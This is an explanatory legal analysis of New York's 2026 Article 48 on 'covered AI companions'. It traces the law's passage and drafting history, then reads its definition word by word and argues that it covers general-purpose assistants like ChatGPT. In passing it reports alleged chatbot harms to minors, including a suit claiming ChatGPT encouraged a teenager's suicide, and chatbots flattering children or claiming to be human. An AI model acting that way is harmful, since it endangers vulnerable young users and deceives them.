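# Why New York's 2026 definition of "covered AI companion" reaches ChatGPT-style assistants

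## The 2026 law and the chatbots it governs

Article 48 of New York's General Business Law regulates how artificial intelligence chatbots behave toward users under eighteen. The General Business Law contains many of the state's consumer protection rules, and Article 48 adds sections 1800 to 1805. These sections list twelve kinds of chatbot behaviour as "unsafe AI companion features" and prohibit companies from providing any of them to minors in the state. The article takes effect on 1 January 2027.

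The article defines its central term, "covered AI companion", by the technology a system uses and the way it answers. A product can meet the definition even if nobody designed or advertised it as a friend. The definition is therefore much wider than the everyday meaning of "AI companion", which is a chatbot that a company sells as a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character to talk to.

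### Passage and signing

Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a Democrat who chairs the State Senate's Committee on Internet and Technology, introduced the bill on 27 January 2026. The printed text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists thirteen other senators as sponsors. Assembly Member Alex Bores, also a Democrat, sponsored the matching Assembly bill. The Senate version is numbered S9051B and the Assembly version A10379C, with the last letter marking an amended printing. Gonzalez's committee approved the Senate bill on 25 February, along with a bill to stop chatbots from impersonating licensed professionals, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026).

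Attorney General Letitia James, whose office will enforce the article, helped shape it. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the large technology companies, said the sponsors developed the bill with her. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for families, led much of the public campaign. Its chief executive, James Steyer, wrote a newspaper opinion piece with the attorney general, which the group recommended to legislative staff in a fact sheet, *Prohibition on unsafe chatbot features for minors* (2026). When the bill passed, Common Sense Media thanked the thousands of parents who had called, emailed or travelled to Albany, the state capital.

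The Senate passed the bill unanimously on Thursday 4 June and the Assembly passed it the next day, as Pluribus News reported in *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids*. The Assembly's vote was also unanimous, and both votes came at the end of the legislative session.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on Wednesday 28 October 2026, days before she stood for re-election, along with a separate law on baby monitor security. Her press release is dated 28 October, according to *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026), which cites the governor's office, also gives Wednesday, as does LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, an account of the signing event for IAPP, a professional association for privacy workers.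 Gioino's *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human* (2026), in Fortune, gives Tuesday, but the article is timestamped 6 a.m. on the 28th, so she may well have written it before the ceremony.

The signed bill is Chapter 368 of the year's laws, a number that Bot Mutiny took from the Senate's bill page. The bill's last section sets the effective date as 1 January 2027, which the Associated Press and IAPP also reported. Bot Mutiny found a news report that gave 1 June 2027, but the bill's text contradicts that date. The governor's office said only that the restrictions would apply "in the coming months".

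### Assistants and companion products

A generative AI system is a program that produces new text, images or sound. A spam filter also uses AI, but it only labels the emails it receives. To build a system that writes, developers train a model on a very large body of text, from which it learns the patterns of the language and much of the information the text contains. When a user types a message, the model composes a reply one fragment at a time, with each fragment depending on what came before. A chatbot is a generative AI system that people use by conversing with it.

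OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known general-purpose assistant. A user can ask it to explain a chemistry problem, shorten a letter, fix code or talk through a quarrel with a friend. On Character.AI, users choose or create a character with a name and a personality, and they come to talk with that character. The two products use similar technology but differ in what their companies designed them to do and how they present them to the public.

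People who follow chatbot legislation treat this as a basic division. Gluck and Fryc, who track state bills for the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, separate "companion chatbots" from "chatbots" and reserve the first term mostly for systems that developers design to simulate ongoing relationships. New York's earlier statute on the subject, Article 47 of the same General Business Law, makes the same distinction. It has been in force since 5 November 2025 and requires companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine, among other safeguards. *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, by the law firm Manatt, explains that Article 47 defines an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship. Such a system remembers past conversations, asks about the user's emotions unprompted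 and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters.

Assistants and companion products are much easier to tell apart than the ways young people use them. In the Newsday report *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, Yanes (2026) cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had turned to chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The researchers' examples were ChatGPT, Gemini, Character.AI and Meta AI, so the figure combines assistants with a companion product and does not show how much of this use involved each type.

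The most prominent death in the campaign for the law also involved an assistant. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* that Hochul cited his case and that his parents campaigned for the bill. His parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot encouraged him. Earlier in October, eight states had also sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults. OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children into the product. None of these suits depends on Article 48, but they help explain why legislators who spoke of "companions" had ChatGPT in mind.

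### How Article 48 works

Section 1800 defines the systems the article covers as generative AI with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", and it lists the twelve unsafe features. Section 1801 bars a company from providing any of those features to a user in New York unless it has first used a permitted method to establish that the user is not a minor, so a user of unknown age faces the same restrictions as a child. It also exempts systems that a company offers solely for certain narrow purposes, such as customer service. Under section 1802, the attorney general enforces the article and may sue for an injunction, damages and civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The remaining sections limit the article to users who are physically in New York, set temporary standards for checking age, and let the attorney general write rules.

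The duty falls on the "operator", meaning any person or business that provides a covered AI companion to a user, including the business's members, affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners. OpenAI is the operator when a teenager in Buffalo opens ChatGPT. A company can also be an operator without having built the model. If a tutoring firm licenses a model from a large laboratory and offers it in a chat window under its own name, the tutoring firm provides the system to the student. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, warns businesses in that position not to treat the law as their supplier's problem alone.

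It is less clear whether the laboratory behind such a product is also an operator. The definition depends on providing the system "to a user", which fits the tutoring firm better than a supplier that never deals with the student. News reports blurred this distinction. Levy (2026), in the Associated Press story *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, wrote that a violation could expose a chatbot's "developer" to a lawsuit. OpenAI is both developer and operator of ChatGPT, because it develops the system and provides it to the public, but many smaller products run on a model developed by another company. The statutory article also defines a "responsible party", which includes any individual who effectively controls an operator's compliance, but the term appears nowhere outside the definitions, so its purpose is unclear.

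Besides money, the attorney general can ask a court to make an operator give up its profits and destroy unlawfully obtained data, along with any algorithm trained on it. The article voids clauses in a company's terms of service that would let it escape liability. A court can hold affiliated companies liable together if they have arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability. The attorney general must also run a website where the public can submit complaints. Users cannot sue under the article, so its meaning in practice will depend heavily on which operators the attorney general chooses to pursue.

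### A ban on features

Many people learned of the law through headlines about a ban on companion bots. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (June 2026) described the bill in its summary as prohibiting companies from offering "companion" chatbots to anyone under eighteen. LaCasse's article describes the law correctly, but its subheading refers to "banning companion chatbots for children". Gonzalez's side used similar shorthand when the New York State Senate titled its February release "AI Chatbot Ban for Minors".

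Section 1801 makes it unlawful to provide the listed features to minors or to users whose age the operator has not checked, but Article 48 bans no product. A fifteen-year-old may still use ChatGPT and Character.AI after 1 January if the operators withhold those features. The article does not stop an adult who has passed an age check from having all twelve. Yanes reported the law as a duty to block harmful features, and the law firm Fox Rothschild described the bill as a prohibition of "certain AI companion features". Levy lists "shutting down the chatbot" among the possible penalties, but a court would have to order that against an operator that had broken the law.

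For some companion products, banning the features comes close to banning the product. Brinsa cites the Future of Privacy Forum's observation that unsolicited emotional questions are one of the traits that define an AI companion under Article 47, and that Article 48 now lists them as unsafe for minors. A virtual boyfriend without simulated feelings, claims of a relationship or memory of what the user has confided has little left to offer a teenager, while an assistant that explains algebra keeps most of its use without these features.

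Business groups doubt that minors would keep access even to assistants. The Business Council of New York State, an employers' lobby, argued in May that an earlier draft would "effectively ban minors" from tools they increasingly need, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The council was predicting how companies would react to the bill, not describing anything the law itself prohibits.

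The word "companion" in these reports has misled readers more than the word "ban". Levy calls the systems under the law "companion chatbots" and does not say whether ChatGPT is one of them, though his story mentions the eight states' suit against OpenAI. Yanes names ChatGPT and Gemini among the chatbots that young people consult but also does not say which of them the law covers.

The wider reading came mostly from commentators and the bill's opponents. A week after the signing, Brinsa wrote that the definition does not require a company to design or market its product as a friend, and that a general-purpose assistant "can therefore fall within its scope", subject to the exemptions. In *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, the newsletter Popular AI (2026) also described the law as one on "AI assistants", whose adult users may now face age checks. Months earlier,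 the Business Council had objected to a draft with the same core wording. Its memorandum, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, complained that the definition was far broader than the one in Article 47 and would capture beneficial tools.

Bot Mutiny is more guarded. It agrees that the definition is not limited to products marketed as companions, but it holds that the bill and the governor's press release do not settle whether chatbots that answer on any topic are covered, since a broad reading of the text is not a ruling. It is right that the authorities have not settled this, because the article is not yet in force and Bot Mutiny found no regulation or court decision that applies it to a named product. But this is a weak reason to expect a narrow outcome. The definition "includes but is not limited to" AI companions in the Article 47 sense, so the legislature must have meant to cover something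 besides them, and assistants like ChatGPT are the obvious candidates. It remains to explain how a bill about companions came to have a definition that does not require one, and whether anything else in the article excludes these assistants.

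## How "advanced chatbot" became "covered AI companion"

Senator Gonzalez's bill of January 2026 regulated "advanced chatbots" and did not use the term "AI companion". On 1 June, three days before the Senate voted, the sponsors replaced "advanced chatbot" with "covered AI companion" throughout the bill but did not change the definition, which brings ChatGPT within Article 48. The word "companion" came from Article 47, where it refers to a much smaller group of products.

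### The 2025 definition

Article 47 became law through the 2025 state budget. Governor Hochul had put it in her executive budget, according to *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. In the New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (2025), Gonzalez traced it to two of her own bills. Assembly Member Vanel's bill A6767, introduced on 13 March 2025, used the same article number and opening definitions and a similar notice to users. Its definition of "AI companion" was much looser than the enacted one.

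A6767, the New York State Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025), defined an AI companion as a system that simulates "social human interaction" by remembering past exchanges and the user's preferences, asking questions, giving advice and conversing about personal well-being. ChatGPT does all of these things in ordinary use. For example, it asks users what they meant and advises them on sleep, exams and break-ups. The bill excluded only systems that businesses use to tell customers about products and accounts. OpenAI could still have argued that it built ChatGPT to answer requests, not to simulate social interaction, but it would have had few other arguments.

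The enacted text, section 1700(4) in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), is tighter in almost every phrase. It requires a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship", and the system must do so in three ways:

- it keeps information about earlier conversations and the user's preferences, in order to personalise the exchange and keep the user engaged;
- it asks emotional questions that the user did not invite and that go beyond answering what the user wrote;
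- it keeps up a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

Because the word "and" joins these conditions, a system that meets only two of them is not an AI companion. Under the section, the relationship may be romantic, intimate or platonic, so a system that simulates only friendship can also qualify.

Memory is the easiest condition to establish for ChatGPT. Unless a user has switched the function off, the assistant can use details from earlier conversations, such as her exam dates or her sister's name, in later answers. Because this makes answers more personal, it plausibly keeps people engaged as well as saving them from repeating themselves, though OpenAI could argue that only the second is its purpose. Personal dialogue is nearly as easy to establish, since ChatGPT will discuss a user's divorce for as long as the user wants.

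The criterion about emotional questions is harder to apply. If a student asks ChatGPT to balance a chemical equation, it does so without asking about her mood. If she adds that she failed the last test and that her father is not speaking to her, it may well give advice and then ask how she is coping. OpenAI would argue that this question responds to what she wrote, while the attorney general would argue that she asked for advice and the question goes beyond that. Section 1700 does not specify how often a system must ask such questions, so a court would have to decide whether an occasional one is enough.

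Even an assistant that does all three things may fall outside the definition because of the word "designed". The three behaviours count only if the system was designed to simulate a relationship through them, and OpenAI could argue that it designed ChatGPT to be useful on any subject. Article 47 also excludes a system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could claim that exclusion because many people use ChatGPT for work, study and programming, but people also use it to talk through their quarrels, so the word "primarily" is open to dispute. OpenAI probably had the stronger argument overall, but it could not be sure of winning.

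Law firms advising companies on Article 47 disagreed about its breadth. Manatt thought it covered chatbots that "act as" companions as well as those designed to be companions, which gives little weight to the phrase "designed to". Morrison Foerster thought the law targeted simulated companionship "rather than ordinary task-based chatbots". Mitrani's note for the firm Fenwick, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, referred to systems "marketed as" companions, although Article 47 mentions marketing only in an exclusion. Davis Polk's *California And New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* (2025) stressed that the exclusions exempt several common uses of chatbots. None of the four firms took a position on ChatGPT by name.

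People who compared Article 47 with other laws generally considered it relatively narrow. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) classifies it as a definition of companion chatbots rather than chatbots in general, and lists bills in six other states built on the same model. Drafters in Virginia and Tennessee had already loosened the model by dropping the requirement that the unprompted questions concern emotions. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, the California Broadband & Video Association, an industry group, objected that California's definition of a companion chatbot was too broad and recommended New York's instead. The group presumably meant the definition in Article 47, the only one of New York's two in force so far. Its recommendation suggests that at least some companies expected the New York wording to cover fewer of their products.

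### Three prints of one bill

The January print of Gonzalez's 2026 bill defined an "advanced chatbot" in the words that Article 48 now applies to a "covered AI companion." The definition did not depend on a chatbot's design or memory, or on whether it asked emotional questions or discussed personal matters.

FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Prohibits artificial intelligence companions from using features which are considered unsafe* (2026), shows that the Senate printed two amended versions, print A on 11 May and print B on 1 June. It also shows that the Assembly had already amended its version on 23 March, which is why the Assembly's letters run one ahead of the Senate's. The Assembly's print B therefore corresponds to the Senate's print A and has the same definition of "advanced chatbot". The Assembly's print C is the same as the Senate's print B, according to the New York State Assembly's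 *A10379 Summary*.

The table compares the definitions. The last column considers only whether ChatGPT fits the definition, leaving aside separate exemptions.

| Text | Date | Term | What makes a system fall within it | Does ChatGPT fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A6767 | Introduced March 2025 | AI companion | Simulates social interaction through memory, questions, advice and talk about well-being | Probably |
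| Article 47 | In force November 2025 | AI companion | Designed to simulate a sustained relationship through memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | Arguable |
| S9051, original print | January 2026 | Advanced chatbot | Generative AI with a natural language interface and "ongoing, adaptive responses" | Yes |
| S9051, print A | May 2026 | Advanced chatbot | Same words | Yes |
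| S9051, print B | June 2026 | Covered AI companion | Same words, with AI companions expressly included | Yes |

Print A kept the definition but changed how the bill treated companionship. In January, the list of unsafe features had begun with a general entry, the simulation of "companionship or an interpersonal relationship", and had listed personal opinions, flattery, emotional questions and other behaviour as forms of it. Print A made each behaviour an unsafe feature in its own right and kept the phrase about companionship only in the attorney general's power to add more features by regulation. The drafters had therefore removed the idea of companionship from most of the prohibitions by the time the word "companion" entered the bill's name. An operator could have argued under the January text that an assistant's opinion of a novel does not simulate companionship, but the later prints leave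 much less room for that argument.

Print B, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), is the version Hochul signed. It changed "chatbot" to "AI companion" in the article's heading and in the official description of the bill's purpose. Its definitions of artificial intelligence and generative AI match those in the earlier Article 47, whereas the January print and print A had left both terms undefined. Its new definition of "operator" follows Article 47's formula about affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners, and it drops the separate category of "chatbot developer".

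"AI companion" takes its meaning from paragraphs (a) and (b) of section 1700(4), which set out the three conditions and the kinds of relationship, but print B uses the term only as an example of what the article covers. Its definition of a covered AI companion repeats the January wording and adds that the category "includes but is not limited to an AI companion". Article 48 therefore covers a product that meets all three of Article 47's conditions. It also covers a chatbot that meets none of them, provided that the chatbot is generative AI with the required interface and responses.

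Much of the renaming looks mechanical. A "chatbot-user interaction" in print A became a "covered AI companion-user interaction" in print B, and the twelve features kept almost all of their wording. The definition of "responsible party" no longer serves a purpose and is left over from the January print, which let injured users sue a responsible party. Print A removed that right, but the amendments left the definition in place.

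### Why the sponsors started with chatbots

Common Sense Media, which helped Gonzalez develop the bill, gave the clearest statement that the sponsors' allies wanted to reach general-purpose assistants. Its fact sheet of 19 May said that AI companions are popular with young people, but that more of them use "general-purpose advanced chatbots", which can harm them in the same ways. It described children who begin with schoolwork, move on to personal subjects and come to treat the replies as advice from a trusted friend. A definition based on how a company designed or sold its product would not cover a homework assistant that a child has come to use in this way.

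An advocacy group's fact sheet does not show what every legislator understood, and the group wrote it while the bill still used the term "advanced chatbot". But the sponsors gave the same kind of reason after the name changed. Bloomberg Government reported that on 5 June, when the Assembly passed the renamed bill, Bores cited the death of Adam Raine, the teenage ChatGPT user, to explain why legislators had to regulate chatbot developers. If Bores and Gonzalez had meant the new name to limit the bill to companion products, the bill might no longer have covered the product in his main example.

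The bill's structure also gave its drafters a reason to avoid Article 47's definition, whether or not they had it in mind. Article 47 covers a system only if it meets three conditions, one of which is asking unprompted emotional questions. Operators of those systems must then give notices and follow a crisis protocol. Article 48 forbids operators to provide such questions to minors. If Article 48 had used the Article 47 definition, an operator could have taken its chatbot outside the article by stopping the questions. The chatbot could then have flattered a fourteen-year-old, claimed to be human or encouraged her to keep secrets from her parents without breaking Article 48.

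Gonzalez had also used broad definitions before. Gluck and Fryc placed two of her other bills, S5668 on harmful or misleading information and S7263 on chatbots that impersonate professionals, among those that cover any AI that simulates conversation, with no exclusions. Alongside them, the January bill reads as a general chatbot bill that prohibits a list of companion-like behaviours, and that is still a fair description of the law that passed.

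### The change of name

Nobody involved appears to have explained publicly why "advanced chatbot" became "covered AI companion". No reason appears in the bill's prints, the sponsors' press statements or Bloomberg Government's report on the vote. An explanation would most naturally appear in the sponsor's memo, where a New York bill's sponsor explains its purpose and provisions.

The Assembly debate gives some indication of how broad the definition is, but it doesn't explain the name. Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors* (2026) reports that members asked whether the bill would cover household devices and customer service bots. Bores reportedly answered that products with added generative conversation could be covered, depending on what they do. This is weak evidence by itself, because an AI system wrote the summary, which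 calls him "Boris" and wrongly says that the bill takes effect immediately. But his reported answer fits the text, which defines covered systems by their functions, regardless of how companies market them.

The drafters probably chose the new name to match the vocabulary of Article 47, since Print B takes so much else from that article, even the list of people who count as an operator. The name also suited the way the sponsors had always presented the bill. In the New York State Senate's January announcement, *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez warned that "companion chatbots are endangering our youth", although her bill did not use the term.

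Politics may also have played a part. The bill needed the signature of Governor Hochul, who had put Article 47 in her budget. Her spokesperson responded to the Assembly vote by noting that she had proposed the first such guardrails in 2025. She might have found it easier to sign a bill that appeared to extend Article 47 than one that appeared to start over, but this is a guess about motive.

The unchanged definition is a serious obstacle to reading the law as limited to companion products. A company arguing for that reading could point to the new name and heading as signs of what the legislature intended, but the drafters cited Article 47's test by paragraph and still chose not to limit the law to products that meet it.

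### The Business Council's complaint

The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026), the employers' memorandum of 9 May, criticized the wording that Gonzalez had introduced in January. It called the definition of "advanced chatbot" inconsistent with New York law and listed products the definition would cover, including tutoring tools, language-learning apps, coding assistants, shopping assistants and research tools for universities. The council argued that none of these poses the dangers of a companion chatbot. It also asked legislators to let Article 47 work before adding a second, broader statute, because companies were still adapting to the first and the attorney general had not yet had a chance to enforce it.

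The council's comparison of "advanced chatbot" with the definition in S7263 was weak. That definition covers systems that "simulate human-like conversation" to provide information and services. The difference hardly matters for ChatGPT, which mostly simulates conversation to provide information. S7263 was also only a bill. The comparison with Article 47 was much stronger, because that article was already law and its three conditions would exclude nearly every product on the council's list.

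Two days after the memorandum, print A removed some of the provisions that the council had criticised, including a ban on chatbots calling themselves "I", but it kept the definition. Print B then addressed part of the complaint about inconsistency. The two articles now share their basic definitions, and Article 48 now refers to Article 47's AI companion. Article 47 governs AI companions, and Article 48 governs those and many other chatbots.

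Print B did not narrow the definition, although its breadth was the council's main concern. Expressly including AI companions may even have widened it slightly, because Article 47 covers companions that run on any kind of AI, while the January wording covered only generative systems. Print B did add an exemption for some research and efficiency tools, but that exemption is separate from the definition.

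The council's fear of conflicting obligations was probably overstated. Every print of the bill said that Article 48 would not supersede, amend or repeal Article 47, so both apply to a product that meets both definitions. An operator can tell users that they are talking to a machine, as Article 47 requires, and also prevent the chatbot from telling minors that it is human, as Article 48 requires. Still, the operator of a true companion product must now comply with two sets of rules and faces two sets of penalties. The new law also doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is an AI companion under Article 47, so OpenAI must still decide whether it owes users the notices and crisis protocol in that article.

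The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology firms, made a similar complaint throughout the bill's passage. In February, CCIA (2026) told Gonzalez's committee that the bill "completely ignores" Article 47, although the January print already had a clause preserving that law. CCIA repeated the charge on 4 June, after print B had adopted Article 47's definitions, and again on 1 July in a letter asking Hochul to veto the bill. Both later letters mistakenly quoted the old term "advanced chatbot", so they are little help in judging whether the new wording satisfied the industry. Their objection that the definition would capture AI tutors, language apps and research tools still applies, because the words they complained about remain in the definition.

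Print B also created an inconsistency by importing paragraphs (a) and (b) of Article 47's definition without paragraph (c), which contains the exclusions. Article 47 does not treat a system designed and marketed primarily for research as an AI companion, even if it meets all three conditions, but Article 48 does, and exempts research tools only on stricter terms of its own. The same phrase can therefore have different meanings in neighbouring articles of the General Business Law, and a company that relied on the exclusion in 2025 cannot assume it will be exempt in 2027.

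## The definition, word by word

In the text that the New York State Senate published, Section 1800(5) of Article 48 defines a covered AI companion in two sentences. The first describes "a generative artificial intelligence system with a natural language interface". The interface may work through writing or sound, and the system must provide "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". Under the second sentence, the term "includes but is not limited to" every AI companion as defined in Article 47.

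A system that is not an AI companion is covered only if it satisfies every element of the first sentence. The elements are all easy to apply to ChatGPT except "ongoing" and "adaptive", which Article 48 does not define.

### "Generative artificial intelligence"

Section 1800 defines generative AI in three steps. Artificial intelligence is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. An AI model is a component of an information system that uses AI to turn inputs into outputs. Generative AI is the class of models that imitate the patterns in their "input data" to produce new, artificial material, and the section lists text as an example of such material.

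The "input data" here must mainly mean the training material. ChatGPT reproduces patterns from that material when it writes a reply, so OpenAI would have little room to dispute that ChatGPT meets this element.

A scripted menu bot on a bank's website, by contrast, might offer three buttons and show a paragraph that an employee wrote for each. Adding software that matches typed words to the nearest button would only sort requests, and the customer would still read the employee's paragraph. The bot becomes generative once the bank connects it to a model that composes the answers.

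### "System"

The article does not define "system" on its own, but it describes a model as a "component", which suggests that the system is the whole product. For ChatGPT, the system would then include the model, the chat window, OpenAI's standing instructions to the model, the safety filters and the stored memories. The same model can therefore be part of both a covered product and an uncovered one. For example, an insurer that uses the model overnight to summarise claim forms, with no chat window, has not built a covered AI companion.

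The article defines generative AI as a class of models, so "a generative artificial intelligence system" literally means a class-of-models system. The drafting is a little clumsy, but the only sensible reading is a system that uses such a model.

This reading matters for memory because the system retains information from earlier conversations, while the model by itself does not. When ChatGPT uses something from last week's conversation, the product has stored the information and supplied it to the model along with the new message.

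Popular AI points out that the law does not expressly ban owning a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or running a model privately. However, someone who offers the public a companion service built on those weights may still be an operator. The Business Council listed "developer APIs", which let other companies' programs send requests to a model, among the tools that the definition would cover. That is one of the more doubtful items on its list, because an API usually supplies only a component of the system, which is the customer's finished product.

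### "Natural language interface"

A natural language is one that people speak, such as English or Spanish, rather than computer code. The article does not define "interface", but the words "including via writing or sound" cover both typed and spoken chats. "Including" also allows for other channels, such as sign language interpreted through a camera.

An image generator that users control only with sliders for colour and style is generative but has no such interface. If the company adds a box where users type "a red bicycle in the snow", the generator probably has one, even though it returns a picture, because the phrase describes how people use the system and does not restrict what it produces. Whether the generator is a covered AI companion depends on the next two words.

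### "Ongoing"

Criticism of Article 48's vagueness has so far focused mostly on its list of unsafe features. Gluck told Levy that several of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined, and she was concerned about where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The word "ongoing" matters earlier, because it helps determine whether the list applies to a product.

On a broad reading, responses are "ongoing" if the system keeps answering as a conversation continues, as when ChatGPT answers a student's question about photosynthesis and then a follow-up about chlorophyll. On a narrow reading, the responses must continue from one session to the next, so that Tuesday's conversation builds on Monday's.

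The broad reading is more likely. "Ongoing" ordinarily means continuing, which is how Popular AI paraphrases it, and a conversation can continue without a second session. The drafters referred to earlier sessions explicitly when they listed the unsafe features, one of which is the use of personal information acquired from the user more than twelve hours before or "in any previous user session". Section 1800(5) has no comparable phrase. The drafters could also have borrowed one from California's 2025 law, which Davis Polk summarizes as applying to interfaces that sustain relationships "across multiple interactions".

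An operator's best textual argument for reading "ongoing" narrowly comes from Article 47. JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* summarises one of that article's conditions as keeping information on prior interactions to "personalize and facilitate ongoing engagement". Because "ongoing" appears there alongside memory across conversations, the operator could argue that it implies such memory in the next article too. But Article 47 also refers to an "ongoing dialogue" about personal matters, which could take place in a single evening. And if "ongoing" already implied memory, its drafters would have had less need to mention stored information separately.

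The narrow reading would also make the law easy to avoid, much as Article 47's definition would have. The law restricts the use of minors' personal information from earlier sessions, so a cautious operator might turn memory off for minors. If coverage depended on continuity between sessions, turning memory off would also remove the other eleven restrictions, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended.

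It is also unclear what counts as a session, since Brinsa notes that the statute does not define the word. If a student reopens yesterday's conversation with ChatGPT and types another question, the assistant can draw on the earlier messages. A lawyer could call this one long session or two short ones. The broad reading of "ongoing" avoids this problem, but the restriction on memory still depends on what a session is.

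Even on the broad reading, "ongoing" excludes some tools. Suppose a visitor to a recipe website types in what is in their fridge, and a model writes one recipe that the visitor can't reply to. The tool is generative and has a natural language interface, but each answer ends the exchange. The attorney general could argue that the interaction is ongoing because a visitor can use the tool repeatedly, but that reading would leave the word with almost no effect.

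### "Adaptive"

On the broadest reading, a response is adaptive if it adjusts to the user's latest message. A narrower reading would require the system to learn about the user over time and adjust its answers accordingly, for example by giving shorter explanations to someone who has often asked for them.

The grammar favours the broadest reading of "adaptive", that a response depends on the user's message, since the responses are "to user inputs" and the sentence doesn't mention the user's character or history. But an operator could fairly reply that nearly any response depends on the message it answers, so on this reading "adaptive" adds very little to "responses to user inputs".

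A reading between these two would still let the word add something to the definition. A response could be adaptive if it takes account of the conversation so far. When a student writes "simpler, please", ChatGPT rewrites its last explanation in easier words. The software gives the model the earlier messages along with the new one, so this requires no information from previous conversations. People already use the word this way when they call a computerised test "adaptive" because it chooses harder or easier questions according to the candidate's answers within one sitting.

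California's law modestly supports reading "adaptive" as not requiring long-term learning. Morrison Foerster summarise its definition of a companion chatbot as a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs" and can meet a user's social needs. If "adaptive" alone meant that a system gets to know its user, the drafters would have had less reason to add the words about social needs.

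Section 1800(5) requires adaptive responses, which a model can give even if its weights stay fixed. An operator might argue for a still narrower reading, in which the model itself must change as people use it. ChatGPT would probably fail that test, because an ordinary conversation does not alter the model's weights, but the section applies the word "adaptive" to the responses.

By contrast, a toy could generate a new bedtime story whenever a child speaks to it. Even if it did so every night for a year, her words would only start each story and would not affect what happens in it.

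Both supporters and opponents of the bill in Albany seem to have read the two words broadly. Common Sense Media's fact sheet, which supported the bill, used them to explain what generative AI chatbots do in general. It mentioned retaining user data only as one way chatbots simulate companionship, and therefore as something for the bill to restrict. The Business Council, which opposed the bill, said that the definition "sweeps in every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface". That is an overstatement, as the recipe box shows, and an opponent had good reason to make the bill look as broad as possible. The supporters' broad reading is better evidence, though a fact sheet does not bind a court.

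### Assistants with and without memory

The dispute over these words matters much less for an assistant that remembers its users. The table gives the two main readings of each word and shows whether an assistant would satisfy both words.

| "Ongoing" means | "Adaptive" means | Assistant with memory | Assistant without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several turns in one conversation | Adjusting to the latest message | Yes | Yes |
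| Several turns in one conversation | Learning about the user over time | Yes | Probably not |
| Continuity across sessions | Adjusting to the latest message | Yes | No |
| Continuity across sessions | Learning about the user over time | Yes | No |

The answer is only "probably not" because a court might count changes within a long conversation as learning over time. For example, over two hours of revision, an assistant without memory can notice that a student struggles with fractions and adjust its examples. The intermediate reading of "adaptive", which is based on the conversation so far, gives the same results as the broadest one.

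ChatGPT has memory unless the user switches it off, so it satisfies both words however each is read. Switching memory off probably makes no difference, because section 1800(5) defines a system by the responses it provides, and ChatGPT still provides responses that draw on memory to other users. A company that sold an assistant with no memory would have a credible argument that the definition excludes it, but only if a court read at least one of the two words narrowly.

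### The remaining words

"User inputs" is also undefined. It most naturally means whatever the user supplies, including typed messages, speech, and probably photographs and files. A service that emails the same AI-written news digest to every subscriber each morning falls outside the definition because it is not responding to anyone. A chatbot that answers questions is covered even if it also sends messages nobody requested. The drafters evidently expected covered systems to do both, since one of the unsafe features concerns personal opinions in "prompted or unprompted outputs".

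The sentence about AI companions can only add products to the category, and ChatGPT is covered without it. The sentence matters for an app that simulates a girlfriend by using AI to choose from thousands of human-written lines. If that app meets Article 47's conditions, it is a covered AI companion even though it generates no text.

Fox Rothschild reversed the definition when it described the law as applying to "AI companions that provide ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". Read literally, this requires a product to be an AI companion first and also to give such responses. The firm was writing a short summary and may not have intended the difference, but a client who relied on the summary could wrongly conclude that the law didn't cover a homework assistant.

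### What the definition leaves out

Several things that a reader might expect in a law about AI companions are missing from section 1800(5):

- **Purpose.** A system need not exist to provide company. Purpose matters only under the separate exemptions.
- **Marketing.** OpenAI could advertise ChatGPT purely as a tool for office work and it would still fit.
- **Human-like manner.** An assistant that answers in flat, impersonal prose is covered as fully as one with a name and a sense of humour.
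- **Emotional content.** Simulated feelings and questions about the user's mood appear only in the list of unsafe features.
- **Size.** There is no minimum number of users or amount of revenue. An operator can be a single person, so a student who puts a chatbot online for strangers has the same duties as Google.

The definition does not depend on the age of a product's audience either. A chatbot for retired accountants can be a covered AI companion.

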